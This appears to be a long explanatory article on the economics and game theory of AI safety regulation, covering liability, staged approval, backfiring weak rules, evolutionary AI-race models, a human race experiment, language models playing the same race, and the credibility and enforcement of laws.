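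Personal liability targets the people who decide to cheat. A company's shareholders pay its fines, while an executive may gain prestige and a large increase in the value of their own shares from being first. Neither the executive nor the company could pay for a catastrophe, but the company cannot take on an executive's prison sentence or industry ban. In the United States, an executive who willfully certifies a false financial report can already face up to 20 years in prison under the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. A similar rule for AI might require the chief executive to certify that the company had completed its safety tests. It would probably deter false statements better than honest misjudgments, because prosecutors would have to prove what the executive knew.

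### When developers underestimate the danger

Economists often recommend a Pigouvian tax for activities that harm outsiders. The tax equals the harm, so a company that pays it takes the harm into account without the government telling it what to do. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a paper not yet peer reviewed, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) argue that such taxes may fail for AI because developers and regulators disagree about the danger.

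The model has one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its system to everyone or beta test it with a limited group of users. A test may provide information about the system's harms, and the developer then decides whether to release it to everyone or withdraw it. The developer is more optimistic than the rest of society and ignores most of the harm to outsiders, so it releases some systems that society would be better off without.

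A tax on the harm that actually occurs, which works like liability, would correct this if everyone had the same beliefs. But suppose a release is worth 10 to the developer and its customers, and the regulator expects it to do 12 in harm to others while the developer expects only 6. The developer expects to pay 6 in tax and keep 4, so it releases a system that, by the regulator's estimate, does more harm than good. Doubling the tax would stop this release. It would also stop an equally valuable release that both sides expected to do 6 in harm, even though its benefits would exceed its harm.

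The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of the harm in advance. In this example, a charge of 12 would stop the release. Guerreiro and colleagues show that it would still fall short in general, partly because the developer underestimates the harm that it will suffer itself. It also affects how the developer tests. An optimist expects the test to clear the system for a profitable release, so it is willing to expose more people to the system to get an answer. In the model, the best number of test users is

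$$\mu=\kappa\left(\frac{\alpha\Lambda N}{\kappa}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}},$$

up to a maximum of κ, the number at which a test is certain to be informative. N is the population, and α, which is between 0 and 1, determines how the chance of learning something grows with the number of test users. Λ is the expected value of the information divided by the expected cost of exposing one more person. If α is one half and an optimistic developer's Λ is twice the regulator's, the developer will want to test on four times as many people, unless it reaches the maximum first.

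To correct for this, the regulator would have to charge optimistic developers more than pessimistic ones. But it cannot observe what a developer believes, and every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic to pay less.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two-stage approval. The regulator first either allows a full release or requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it decides whether the developer may release the system more widely or must withdraw it. The regulator makes both decisions using its own beliefs, so it doesn't need to know the developer's. In the model, this produces the best possible outcome for society.

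"Best" here means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developer is right and the regulator is too worried, staged approval will delay or block useful systems. The regulator must also understand the test results, which may be difficult if most experts work for developers.

The model assumes that withdrawing a system ends the harm. This is reasonable for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but nobody can recall a system that people have already downloaded. If a release is irreversible, a test has no value in the model because the regulator cannot act on the results. A test could also cause the catastrophe it was meant to detect.

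The model has only one developer, so it contains no race. Staged approval could still help in a race if the law made rivals wait too, because that would remove the threat of a rival releasing early. But the proposal controls who can use a system, not how fast developers build it, so it would do less about dangers that arise during training or internal use.

Similar schemes already exist in finance, where more than 50 regulators have adopted "sandboxes" since the United Kingdom introduced the idea in 2015, according to Guerreiro and colleagues. In a sandbox, companies test products on a limited number of customers. AI developers sometimes restrict a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in April 2026. But in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer left to decide for itself tests on too many people and may then release a system that the regulator would withdraw.

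Staged approval can be combined with liability. In the 2023 version of their paper, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro found that neither regulatory approval nor liability was enough alone. Mandatory testing combined with liability produced the best outcome when testing was cheap, even if the developer could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

A rule that everyone obeys can still be too weak if it requires too little. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that such a rule can reduce safety when two companies build a product one after the other.

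The first company, the generalist, makes a general-purpose model. The second, the specialist, adapts it for a particular use, such as summarizing doctors' notes. Each pays for its own safety work, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. The regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the generalist's model, the finished product, or both. The generalist moves first and knows how the specialist will respond.

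In the simplest case, revenue equals the level of safety, the companies split the revenue evenly, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The table follows from Laufer and colleagues' formulas.

| Minimum safety required | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
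| **0.40 for the product** | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| **0.49 for the product** | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| **0.50 for the model, 1.00 for the product** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the generalist does. If the generalist did no safety work, the product would reach only 0.25 and the generalist would earn 0.125, so it prefers to do its share. If a rule sets a minimum of 0.40 for the product, the specialist has to bring it up to that level even if the generalist does nothing. The generalist therefore stops doing safety work, saves the whole cost, and earns 0.20, slightly more than before. Safety falls to 0.40, which is less than the companies provided without the rule.

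In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 that applies only to the product makes the product less safe. Below 0.375, the generalist earns more by continuing as before. At 0.50 or above, the rule requires at least as much safety as the companies would provide anyway, so it cannot make the product less safe. A minimum of 1.00 for the product alone would double its safety, but the generalist would leave so much of the work to the specialist that the specialist would make no profit.

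If the law sets suitable minimums for both companies, both earn more than they would without a rule. Each company normally does too little safety work because it pays the full cost and gets only half of the revenue. Both would gain by promising to do more, but the specialist moves last and would do better to break its promise. The generalist knows this, so it does not make the extra effort either. Laufer and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, which the law solves by making both promises binding.

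If the law divides the safety work equally between the two companies, each earns more than it would without a rule when the total is between 0.50 and 1.50. Above 2.00, neither would make a profit, so they would not build the product.

The result does not depend on these particular numbers. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire whenever costs follow a quadratic formula and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. In their simulations, some rules also backfired when the companies could negotiate how to split the revenue.

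The model has only one generalist, though. If several generalists competed for the specialist's business, one that stopped doing safety work might lose its customers to another. Laufer and colleagues leave this question open. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer also cautions that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is plausible for errors in medical summaries but less so for rare catastrophes that mostly harm outsiders. If the market gave companies no reason to prevent such a catastrophe, they would do no safety work without a rule, so even a weak rule could not make things worse. A weak rule is therefore more likely to backfire with ordinary product faults than with the dangers that dominate the debate about an AI race. But in the model, the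 specialist can make up for all the safety work that the generalist leaves undone. Laufer notes that a company adapting another company's AI cannot easily find the flaws it inherits, so a rule that led generalists to do less safety work could be more harmful in practice than in the model.

In the game-theoretic model, a rule for generalists alone never backfires. California's law is closest to this because it applies to the developers of the largest AI models. The EU's AI Act places requirements on both these developers and the companies that build applications. Rules that cover both can still backfire if the requirement for the generalist is too low. In the example, a minimum of 0.10 for the generalist's model and 0.40 for the product would reduce the product's safety from 0.50 to 0.40.

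## Do fines, rewards or pledges work in simulated races?

An overly strict rule can also do harm by blocking fast work that carries little risk. Since 2019, The Anh Han of Teesside University and several co-authors have studied this problem with models in which developers race, punish or help each other, and copy whoever does best. In these models, sanctions, rewards and enforced pledges can all make unsafe development less common. But when people played a similar race for money, they behaved very differently than such a model predicts.

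### A race between imitators

In evolutionary game theory, each player in a population follows a simple strategy and earns a payoff against the others. Players then compare results, and those who earned less tend to copy those who earned more, though occasionally a player tries a strategy at random. Strategies that earn more therefore spread, even if no player works out which choice is best.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. A safe developer pays a cost c in each round and needs W rounds to finish. An unsafe one avoids this cost and works s times as fast. In every round the two share an income b in proportion to their speeds, and the first to finish wins a prize B, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that is unsafe half the time does so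 with probability p/2.

The table shows average payoffs per round when nobody detects unsafe work. It uses the main example, where c is 1, b is 4, s is 1.5, W is 100 and B is 10,000.

| | p = 20% | p = 60% | p = 70% | p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unsafe against a safe rival** | 122 | 61 | 46 | 15 |
| **Both safe** | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| **Both unsafe** | 62 | 31 | 23 | 8 |
| **Safe against an unsafe rival** | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

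The race is a Deadlock at a 20% risk, a prisoner's dilemma at 60% and a stag hunt at 70% and 90%.

When the prize is much larger than the income from each round, two formulas divide up the possibilities. Two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones when

$$p>1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

Safe play spreads through the population only when

$$p>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

The second threshold is higher because an unsafe developer takes the whole prize from a safe rival. If half the population is safe, a safe developer wins half a prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins a whole prize against a safe rival and half a prize against an unsafe one. It therefore wins three times as much on average, and it wins s times as fast. The risk has to be high enough to offset both advantages.

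| Speed of unsafe work (s) | Developers earn more if all are safe above | Safe play spreads above |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 9% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 33% | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 83% |
| 3 | 67% | 89% |

Han and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. Above this range, safe development spreads without intervention. Below it, in what they call the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and also gives developers the highest average payoff, so Han and colleagues argue that regulation there would do harm.

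More competitors make the dilemma zone larger. With five developers in each race and s at 1.5, safe play spreads only when the risk is above 94%, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others.

Retaliation does not help in these short races. Han and colleagues add a strategy that starts safe and then copies the rival's last move, but the thresholds stay the same. A developer using this strategy is half a step behind by the time it responds, and it never catches up.

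### Short races and long ones

The results change if the prize is so far away that developers care mainly about their income from each round. In the main example, this happens when the race takes much more than 10,000 rounds. Retaliation then works, because an unsafe developer faces its rival's response for a very long time. With a million rounds and no detection, starting safe and then copying the rival does better than always being unsafe once the risk is above 25%. Developers would earn more if they were all unsafe at any risk below 50%, so between 25% and 50% they are more careful than is good for their profits.

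Detection also matters much more in a long race. In the model, a developer caught working unsafely loses its income for that round. If the authorities caught unsafe work in half of all rounds, the strategy of always working safely would spread in the million-round race even with no risk of disaster. In the 100-round race, the same detection rate would make almost no difference, because a developer would lose at most 4 in a round, while the prize is worth 100 or more per round.

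A penalty that took away the prize, by contrast, would work like a disaster. If the risk of disaster were 60%, an authority would need about a 44% chance of imposing such a penalty for safe play to spread. A developer that expects to win a decisive advantage soon may therefore ignore a fine that would deter it in an ordinary market.

### Who bears the disaster

The innovation zone depends on defining social welfare narrowly, as the average payoff of the developers. The model leaves out customers and bystanders, and an unsafe developer loses only its own earnings in a disaster. Speed also counts as a benefit in itself because payoffs are averaged per round, so a race that finishes in two-thirds of the time is worth 1.5 times as much.

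Adding harm to outsiders makes the zone much smaller. Suppose each disaster costs the public k times what it costs the developer. With the other assumptions unchanged, safe development is better for everyone combined when

$$p>\frac{1-1/s}{1+k}.$$

With s at 1.5, the threshold is 33% if outsiders lose nothing and about 3% if they lose nine times as much as the developer. In the second case, at a 20% risk, developers would profit from racing but the public would want them to stop. Benefits to customers would raise the threshold again.

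Han and colleagues test a version in which a disaster also destroys some or all of the safe rival's earnings. The thresholds do not change in the short race, because a safe developer facing an unsafe one earns almost nothing anyway. This version leaves out harm to anyone outside the race, so it does not answer the objection.

Imitation in the model also depends on there being many races, because only developers that survive to race again can copy a successful strategy. The 100 developers in the simulation are all alike and equally likely to meet, while the real industry has a few leading companies of unequal strength. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* cites other work showing that differences between competitors can change how common unsafe development is.

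A simple calculation shows one way this could happen. In the main example, an unsafe developer finishes in about 67 rounds, so a safe rival that starts with more than a third of the work done will finish first. The weaker developer would then gain nothing by cutting corners unless the leader had a setback. With a smaller lead, the leader would lose to an unsafe rival unless it cut corners too.

### Sanctions and rewards between rivals

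In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) let safe developers slow down unsafe rivals with sanctions, such as reporting misconduct or refusing to work with them, or speed up safe ones with rewards, such as sharing knowledge or staff. Using either also slows down the developer that does so.

The table applies their formulas to the same 100-round race. The last column gives the risk above which a developer using the incentive has the advantage over an unsafe one.

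| Incentive | Change in rival's speed | Loss of own speed | Advantage above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0 | 0 | 78% |
| **Sanction** | −0.5 | 0.5 | 72% |
| **Sanction** | −1 | 1 | 60% |
| **Sanction** | −1.5 | 1.5 | 33% |
| **Reward** | +1 | 1 | 78% |
| **Reward** | +1 | 0.5 | 67% |
| **Reward** | +3 | 1.5 | 44% |

A sanction can work even if it slows the developer that imposes it as much as its target. When both lose 1 unit of speed, the safe developer stops completely. The unsafe one still wins but takes about three times as long, so its payoff per round is much lower. When both lose 1.5, neither makes any progress, and the sanction works throughout the dilemma zone. A reward helps only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses.

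Free riding weakens both rewards and sanctions. A safe developer that accepts rewards without giving any always does better than one that gives them, so rewards remain rare. They can still start a cycle in which developers that reward others replace unsafe ones and are then gradually replaced by safe developers that don't. The problem is milder for sanctions. When no unsafe developers are left, those willing to punish earn no more than other safe developers, so the number of punishers can drift down until unsafe developers return.

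In the dilemma zone, sanctions generally reduce unsafe play at least as much as rewards do. Rewards do better only when giving one slows the giver but speeds up the recipient by much more.

Strong sanctions can lower developers' payoffs in the innovation zone. If a safe developer can cut an unsafe rival's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 while its own falls only from 1 to 0.9, it wins the race, so its strategy can spread even when unsafe work carries little risk. At a risk of 20%, moving the whole population from unsafe to safe play would cut each developer's payoff from 62 to 51. Rewards do not have this effect in the simulations, because ordinary safe developers soon replace those that reward others, and unsafe developers can still displace the ordinary safe ones.

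Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the level of risk is unknown and sanctions when it is clearly high. For AI, this advice depends heavily on ignoring harm to people outside the race. If a disaster could do great harm to the public, suppressing some profitable development might do much less harm than failing to suppress a dangerous project. Rewards that speed up safe developers could also be dangerous if the risk grows when capabilities advance faster than safety research, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Han and colleagues don't model this danger, since they assume safe work is harmless at any speed.

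Unlike government fines or subsidies, these incentives come from rivals, who bear the losses themselves. A public authority could punish a developer without sacrificing its own position in a race, and it could fund rewards from taxes. That would avoid the free riding, but the 2020 model does not include such an authority.

### Pledges that bind only those who make them

A regulator that knew the risk could impose sanctions only in the dilemma zone, but the risk of a new technology is hard to know in advance. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, propose letting developers choose whether to pledge to work safely. Developers make the pledge before a race, and it takes effect only if both agree. Either the other developer or an outside institution can then punish a developer that breaks the pledge, but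 a developer that never pledged is not punished for working unsafely.

In the simulation, some developers pledge to work safely and keep their word, and some of these also punish developers that break their pledges. Others pledge but work unsafely. The rest refuse to pledge, and work either safely or unsafely. Developers that would keep a pledge work unsafely if their rival refuses to make one.

The payoffs in the first table suggest why this can work. At a 60% risk, a developer that refuses to pledge meets an unsafe rival and gets 31. If both pledge and keep their word, each gets 51, minus any cost of making the pledge. A developer that pledged and then cheated would get 61, but a sanction that cut its speed from 1.5 to 1.2 would reduce this to about 49, so it would do better to keep its word. At a 20% risk, both developers earn more by racing, so they refuse to pledge and nobody punishes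 them.

Han and colleagues report that pledges need enforcement to be effective. In their model, enforced pledges give socially beneficial outcomes throughout the short race, and more safety in the dilemma zone than punishment alone. This supports laws that penalize a company for breaking its own safety commitments, as California's does, though the model's sanctions are much stronger relative to the prize than a $1 million fine.

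Letting developers refuse a pledge is harmless only if they bear all the losses from a disaster. If outsiders lose nine times as much as developers do, the public would want safe development at risks from about 3% to 33%, but neither developer would pledge. A compulsory rule could cover these cases. The simulation has only two developers in each race. If a pledge among ten developers took effect only when all ten agreed, the one least worried about the danger could block it.

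### People in the same race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tests whether people behave as such models predict. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each played one race against another participant, with unsafe work again 1.5 times as fast as safe work. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The winner received 100 points, worth £2, on top of smaller payments in every round.

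Each unsafe choice added to the risk that the winner would lose all its earnings from the race. For a player who always chose the unsafe option, this risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The loser faced no such risk.

If players can only be always safe or always unsafe, a lone unsafe player expects 121.6(1 − p) and its safe rival 5.4, compared with 59 each when both are safe and 68(1 − p) each when both are unsafe. Joint safety is an equilibrium when

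$$p\ge 1-\frac{59}{121.6}\approx 0.515,$$

and joint unsafe play is an equilibrium when

$$p\le 1-\frac{5.4}{68}\approx 0.921.$$

Between these thresholds, the race is a stag hunt. At a risk of 60%, a player should act safely if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too. At a risk of 90%, it needs to be only about 3% sure.

These thresholds no longer hold if players can react to each other. A player can then open with one unsafe move, copy its rival after that, and finish half a step ahead of a player who is always safe, at little risk. With such strategies available, always playing safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. At 90%, the only equilibrium strategy is to start safe and then copy the rival. At 10% and 60%, all the equilibrium strategies start unsafe.

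An evolutionary model built for the experiment gives similar predictions. The table compares the model's predictions, as reported in *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026), with participants' choices from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Participants analyzed | Predicted unsafe choices | Actual unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 98% | 56% |
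| 90% | 136 | 2% | 56% |

The experiment's main planned test was whether people would act more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they did not. The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing early results. That group chose unsafe work more often, but 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. After controlling for nationality and other characteristics, the researchers found no significant difference between the risk levels.

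The evolutionary model can fit the data better if imitation is much noisier. In the best-fitting version, a player who sees someone earning 50 points more copies them only 62% of the time, whereas copying would be practically certain in the version used for the predictions above. However, participants played only one race, so they couldn't learn from experience which strategies worked. The results are therefore evidence against using the model to predict how people first behave, but they don't test what would happen after many races.

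Participants responded more clearly to their rivals than to the risk. Their odds of making an unsafe choice more than doubled after their rival made one. This fits the idea that a law could reduce unsafe work by assuring each developer that the others are being careful.

The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each step a participant was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was only just statistically significant, and it was no longer significant when the analysis left out first-round choices. In a simpler analysis, players who were ahead took slightly more risks, if anything. The test for an effect of position was also unplanned, and players who were ahead had often got there by making unsafe choices, so cause and effect are hard to separate.

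The experiment is weak evidence that harsher penalties would not deter developers, although its risk of losing everything resembles an expected penalty. Participants risked a few pounds, and a player could avoid the penalty by losing the race. A company with lawyers and a board might calculate the cost of a billion-dollar fine more carefully, or its leaders might react to rivals just as the participants did. The experiment also had no victims outside the race and no authority that could investigate or punish anyone.

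### Language models in the same race

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the two-player race against copies of themselves, and compared their choices with those of the people in the experiment. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

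Most of the models also varied much less than people in how they played. The researchers checked every race against eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human participants. Almost all of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. Opus 5 was unsafe in almost every round when the risk was low and in almost none when it was high. GPT-5.4-nano was the exception. Its average of 54% was close to the human one, but about half of its races fitted none of the patterns.

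It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B, an older, smaller model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about the state of the race after a move and 17% of questions about expected payoffs. A model can therefore produce plausible moves without tracking who is winning.

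The wording of the instructions also affected the results. Describing a company's executive as very willing to take risks, rather than very cautious, raised the rate of unsafe choices by between 50 and 98 percentage points across the models tested this way. People's scores on a separate test of willingness to take risks had almost no relation to how they played. A government that tested a draft law on simulated companies could therefore get opposite answers depending on which language model it used and how it described the executives.

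## Can elected governments keep strict rules in place?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a government imposes the penalties in its laws. But an elected government has its own interests, such as economic growth, tax revenue and winning the next election. These can lead it to pass a strict rule and later decline to enforce it. A developer that expects this has little reason to obey the rule.

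### Threats a government would rather not carry out

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the planner will later want to abandon it even though nothing unexpected has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who made the idea famous in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), gave the example of a government that wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain. It can announce that it will never pay for dams there. People build anyway, because they foresee that once the houses exist, protecting them will be worth the money and the government will build the dams.

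A threat to block an unsafe AI system can fail in the same way. Suppose a government says it will block any system that fails a safety test, and the payoffs are:

| | Developer | Government |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer works carefully** | 3 | 8 |
| **Developer rushes, government allows release** | 5 | 4 |
| **Developer rushes, government blocks release** | −2 | 0 |

If the developer believed the government's threat to block a rushed system, it would work carefully and get 3 instead of −2. But once a rushed system exists, the government gets 4 by allowing its release (10 in jobs, tax revenue and useful services, minus 6 in expected harm) and 0 by blocking it. The developer expects the government to allow the release, so it rushes.

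The developer will be careful if it thinks the chance of a block, q, is above about 29%, because its expected payoff from rushing, 5 − 7q, is then less than the 3 it gets from care. The threat to block is believable if the expected harm is above 10, because the government then does better by blocking the system. If the expected harm is below 2, the government prefers the rushed system to the careful one. The problem arises between these levels, where the government wants care but will not block a rushed system at the last moment.

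Acting earlier helps. If a developer needs approval before it starts training, the government can reject a hasty plan and the developer can come back with a careful one. A rejection then leads to the government's best outcome instead of its worst.

In June 2026 the US government took a profitable system off the market. It ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both for all customers to comply. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described this as the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of its security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the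 model’s return* reports that the government lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

The episode shows that a government will sometimes block a system despite the drawbacks, though this block lasted less than three weeks. It is weaker evidence that a government would block a system permanently. Officials also issued the order at their discretion, so developers could not have used it to tell in advance which systems the government would block.

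### How an expected repeal weakens a law today

Elections add another reason for doubt, because the government that punishes a violation may not be the one that passed the law. Let F be the fine and π the probability that the authorities would catch and punish a violation if the law stayed in force. If punishment takes t years and there is a chance r each year that the government repeals the law or stops enforcing it, the expected penalty is

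$$f=\pi F(1-r)^t.$$

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the expected penalty must be above 2 to deter cheating. A fine of 5 with a one in two chance of punishment gives 2.5, which is enough. But if a case takes three years and the yearly chance of repeal is 20%, the expected penalty falls to 1.28. The developer then gains by cheating when its rival is careful, even though the law is in force on the day it cheats. With that risk of repeal, the fine would have to be above 7.8 to deter cheating.

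Under US federal law, repealing a statute does not cancel penalties for past violations unless the repealing statute expressly says so. But a new administration can still drop an investigation or settle it for a small sum, which affects a developer's decision whether to comply in much the same way as cancelling the penalties would.

A strict law can deter less than a mild one if it provokes more opposition. Suppose a fine of 5 has a 5% yearly chance of repeal, while a fine of 10 provokes enough opposition from developers to raise that chance to 40%. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected penalty is 2.14 under the mild law and 1.08 under the strict one.

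Expecting a delay can also cause one. A developer that expects the government to postpone a rule will put off preparing for it. If enough developers do this, then when the rule is due to take effect, the government has to either postpone it or punish a whole industry.

### Lobbying, expertise and speed

Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that small groups with a lot at stake organize more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $1 billion each and be worth $50 to each of 300 million people. The total benefit is three times the total cost. But each developer has reason to spend millions of dollars fighting the rule, while hardly anyone will campaign for it over $50.

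American lawmaking also favors a bill's opponents, since a federal bill has to pass both chambers of Congress and avoid a presidential veto. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that this makes it much easier to stop or dilute a bill than to pass one. The same obstacles protect a law once passed, because repealing it takes the same majorities.

Regulators may also depend on developers for knowledge. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that governments struggle to turn broad legal goals into technical requirements and therefore hand much of the work to standard-setting bodies outside government. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, a regulator that learns what is feasible mainly from developers may sincerely come to share their view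 of it.

Laws also change more slowly than the technology, so a rule can become weaker even if its wording stays the same. Hadfield and Clark first published their proposal in December 2019, a few months after OpenAI released GPT-2. By the time the journal version came out, OpenAI had reached GPT-5. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ computational operations. Bills before Congress and the Utah legislature still used that threshold in 2026, although developers had learned to get more capability out of the same amount of computing.

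### Are democratic promises more believable?

In *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), James Fearon argued that a leader who makes a public threat and then backs down faces an "audience cost", because citizens think less of a leader who breaks their word. He suggested that democratic leaders can create larger audience costs because voters can remove them, so other countries have more reason to believe their threats. In the example above, the threat to block an unsafe system would be believable if the audience cost of backing down were greater than 4.

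The evidence is mixed on whether audience costs, the domestic penalties leaders face for backing down, make democracies' threats more credible. Michael Tomz (2007) asked Americans about imaginary crises and found that they disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out from the start. But Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard (2011) studied real crises and found that leaders usually avoid threats they cannot retreat from, and that the public cares more about the policy than about consistency. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser (2012) re-examined the data behind earlier findings and found no sign that democracies' threats succeed more often. Jessica Weeks (2008) showed that some autocrats face audience costs too, because members of their own elite can remove them.

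These studies concern military crises. Voters might forgive a government more readily for allowing a popular product than for a humiliation abroad, or they might be angrier if the product later hurt them.

Research on public debt is closer to the problem of keeping a domestic rule. Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989) argued that the English Crown could borrow far more after the revolution of 1688 because Parliament and more independent courts could stop it from defaulting. David Stasavage (2003) found that lenders' confidence also depended on whether the party that represented them controlled Parliament. A safety law may likewise be most secure while people who benefit from it hold power.

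Courts, a free press and whistleblower protection make it harder for a democratic government to abandon a rule in secret. If officials stop enforcing a law, an employee can report the violations, a newspaper can publish them and, in some cases, an outside group can sue. A government without these checks can exempt a favored company without telling anyone. But if it doesn't have to worry about losing an election, it can also keep a policy for decades. In a democracy, developers can also ask the courts to strike down a rule.

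Democratic institutions therefore seem better at stopping governments from quietly granting exemptions than from openly repealing rules. When voters elect a party that promised to repeal a rule, they may punish it for leaving the rule in place.

### When regulators do their job

Even if a law stays in force, the officials who enforce it may prefer to do less work. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model this with three groups. Users decide whether to adopt an AI system, developers whether to comply with safety rules, and regulators whether to enforce them. As in the evolutionary models of the AI race, members of each group copy those who do best.

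Let x be the share of users who adopt the system, y the share of developers who comply and z the share of regulators who enforce. Complying costs a developer $c_P$, and a regulator that enforces the rules imposes a punishment u on each unsafe developer whose system users adopt. Enforcing costs a regulator $c_R$, plus v for each punishment. The gains from good behavior are then:

$$\text{developer: } uxz-c_P \qquad\qquad \text{regulator: } -c_R-x(1-y)v$$

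In this version of the model, users do not know whether a regulator enforces the rules. A regulator's funding depends on how many people adopt AI, so enforcing the rules brings in no extra money and always leaves the regulator worse off. Regulators therefore stop enforcing the rules, and developers stop complying, however severe the official punishment is. All users adopt AI if unsafe AI is still of some use to them, and none do if it harms them.

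Alalawi and colleagues then let the government reward regulators for catching unsafe developers, which can produce a cycle. With the paper's numbers and every user adopting AI, developers comply when more than a third of regulators enforce, and regulators enforce when more than a third of developers are unsafe. Once nearly all developers comply, regulators have almost nobody to catch, so enforcement lapses and unsafe development returns.

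Results are better when users adopt AI only if the regulator has a good record, because a lax regulator then loses its funding. If every user behaves this way and every developer complies, a regulator gains $b_R-c_R$ by enforcing, where $b_R$ is its funding and $c_R$ is the cost of enforcement. In the paper's examples the funding is 4, so enforcement is worthwhile when it costs 0.5 but not when it costs 5. The cost could be that high if advanced systems are very expensive to test. Alalawi and colleagues point out that regulators compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff, and recommend that governments invest in their own testing capacity.

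The regulator in this model is more like a private auditor paid by the job than a public agency funded by the legislature. A legislature could do what the discerning users do in the model by cutting the budget of an agency that doesn't enforce the law. That would matter most for catastrophic risks, because bystanders can't protect themselves from a disaster by refusing to use a product. The model also has no race between developers, so it leaves out much of the temptation to cheat.

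Users need some way to learn which regulators are good. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add journalists and other commentators, who can investigate at a cost or give an opinion without doing so. Suppose an uninformed opinion is wrong with probability $p_w$, a correct one earns a reputational benefit $b_I$ and a wrong one costs $c_w$. If users follow their advice, commentators do better to investigate when

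$$c_I<p_w(b_I+c_w),$$

where $c_I$ is the cost of investigating. If a guess is wrong one time in five and $b_I$ and $c_w$ are both 1, an investigation has to cost less than 0.4. Commentators who are usually right by guessing have little reason to check.

The effect of commentators also depends on whom they investigate. The model's payoffs imply that exposing unsafe developers can substitute for a regulator, because those developers lose their customers, but it gives regulators no extra reason to work. Investigating regulators can make them do their job, because a lax regulator that is exposed loses its funding. Journalists would probably find it easier to expose a faulty product than a dangerous training run inside a company.

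A later model, *Trust or Check?* (2026), defines trust as checking less often. It finds that if users trust AI companies completely, the companies can shift more and more risk onto them. If a good safety record leads people to stop checking, safety can then get worse.

### Licensed private regulators

Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets" to supply the technical skill that governments lack, without letting industry make choices that belong to voters, such as how much risk to accept in exchange for faster innovation.

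In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government sets the results it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents for self-driving cars. Private companies develop ways to achieve those results and apply for a licence to regulate. AI developers must buy the services of a licensed regulator, which can set requirements, monitor compliance and punish violations. The government audits the private regulators and can withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark expect competition between these regulators to produce better methods of oversight, including automated ones, that public agencies would be unlikely to build. A private regulator could also work in many countries, with a licence from each.

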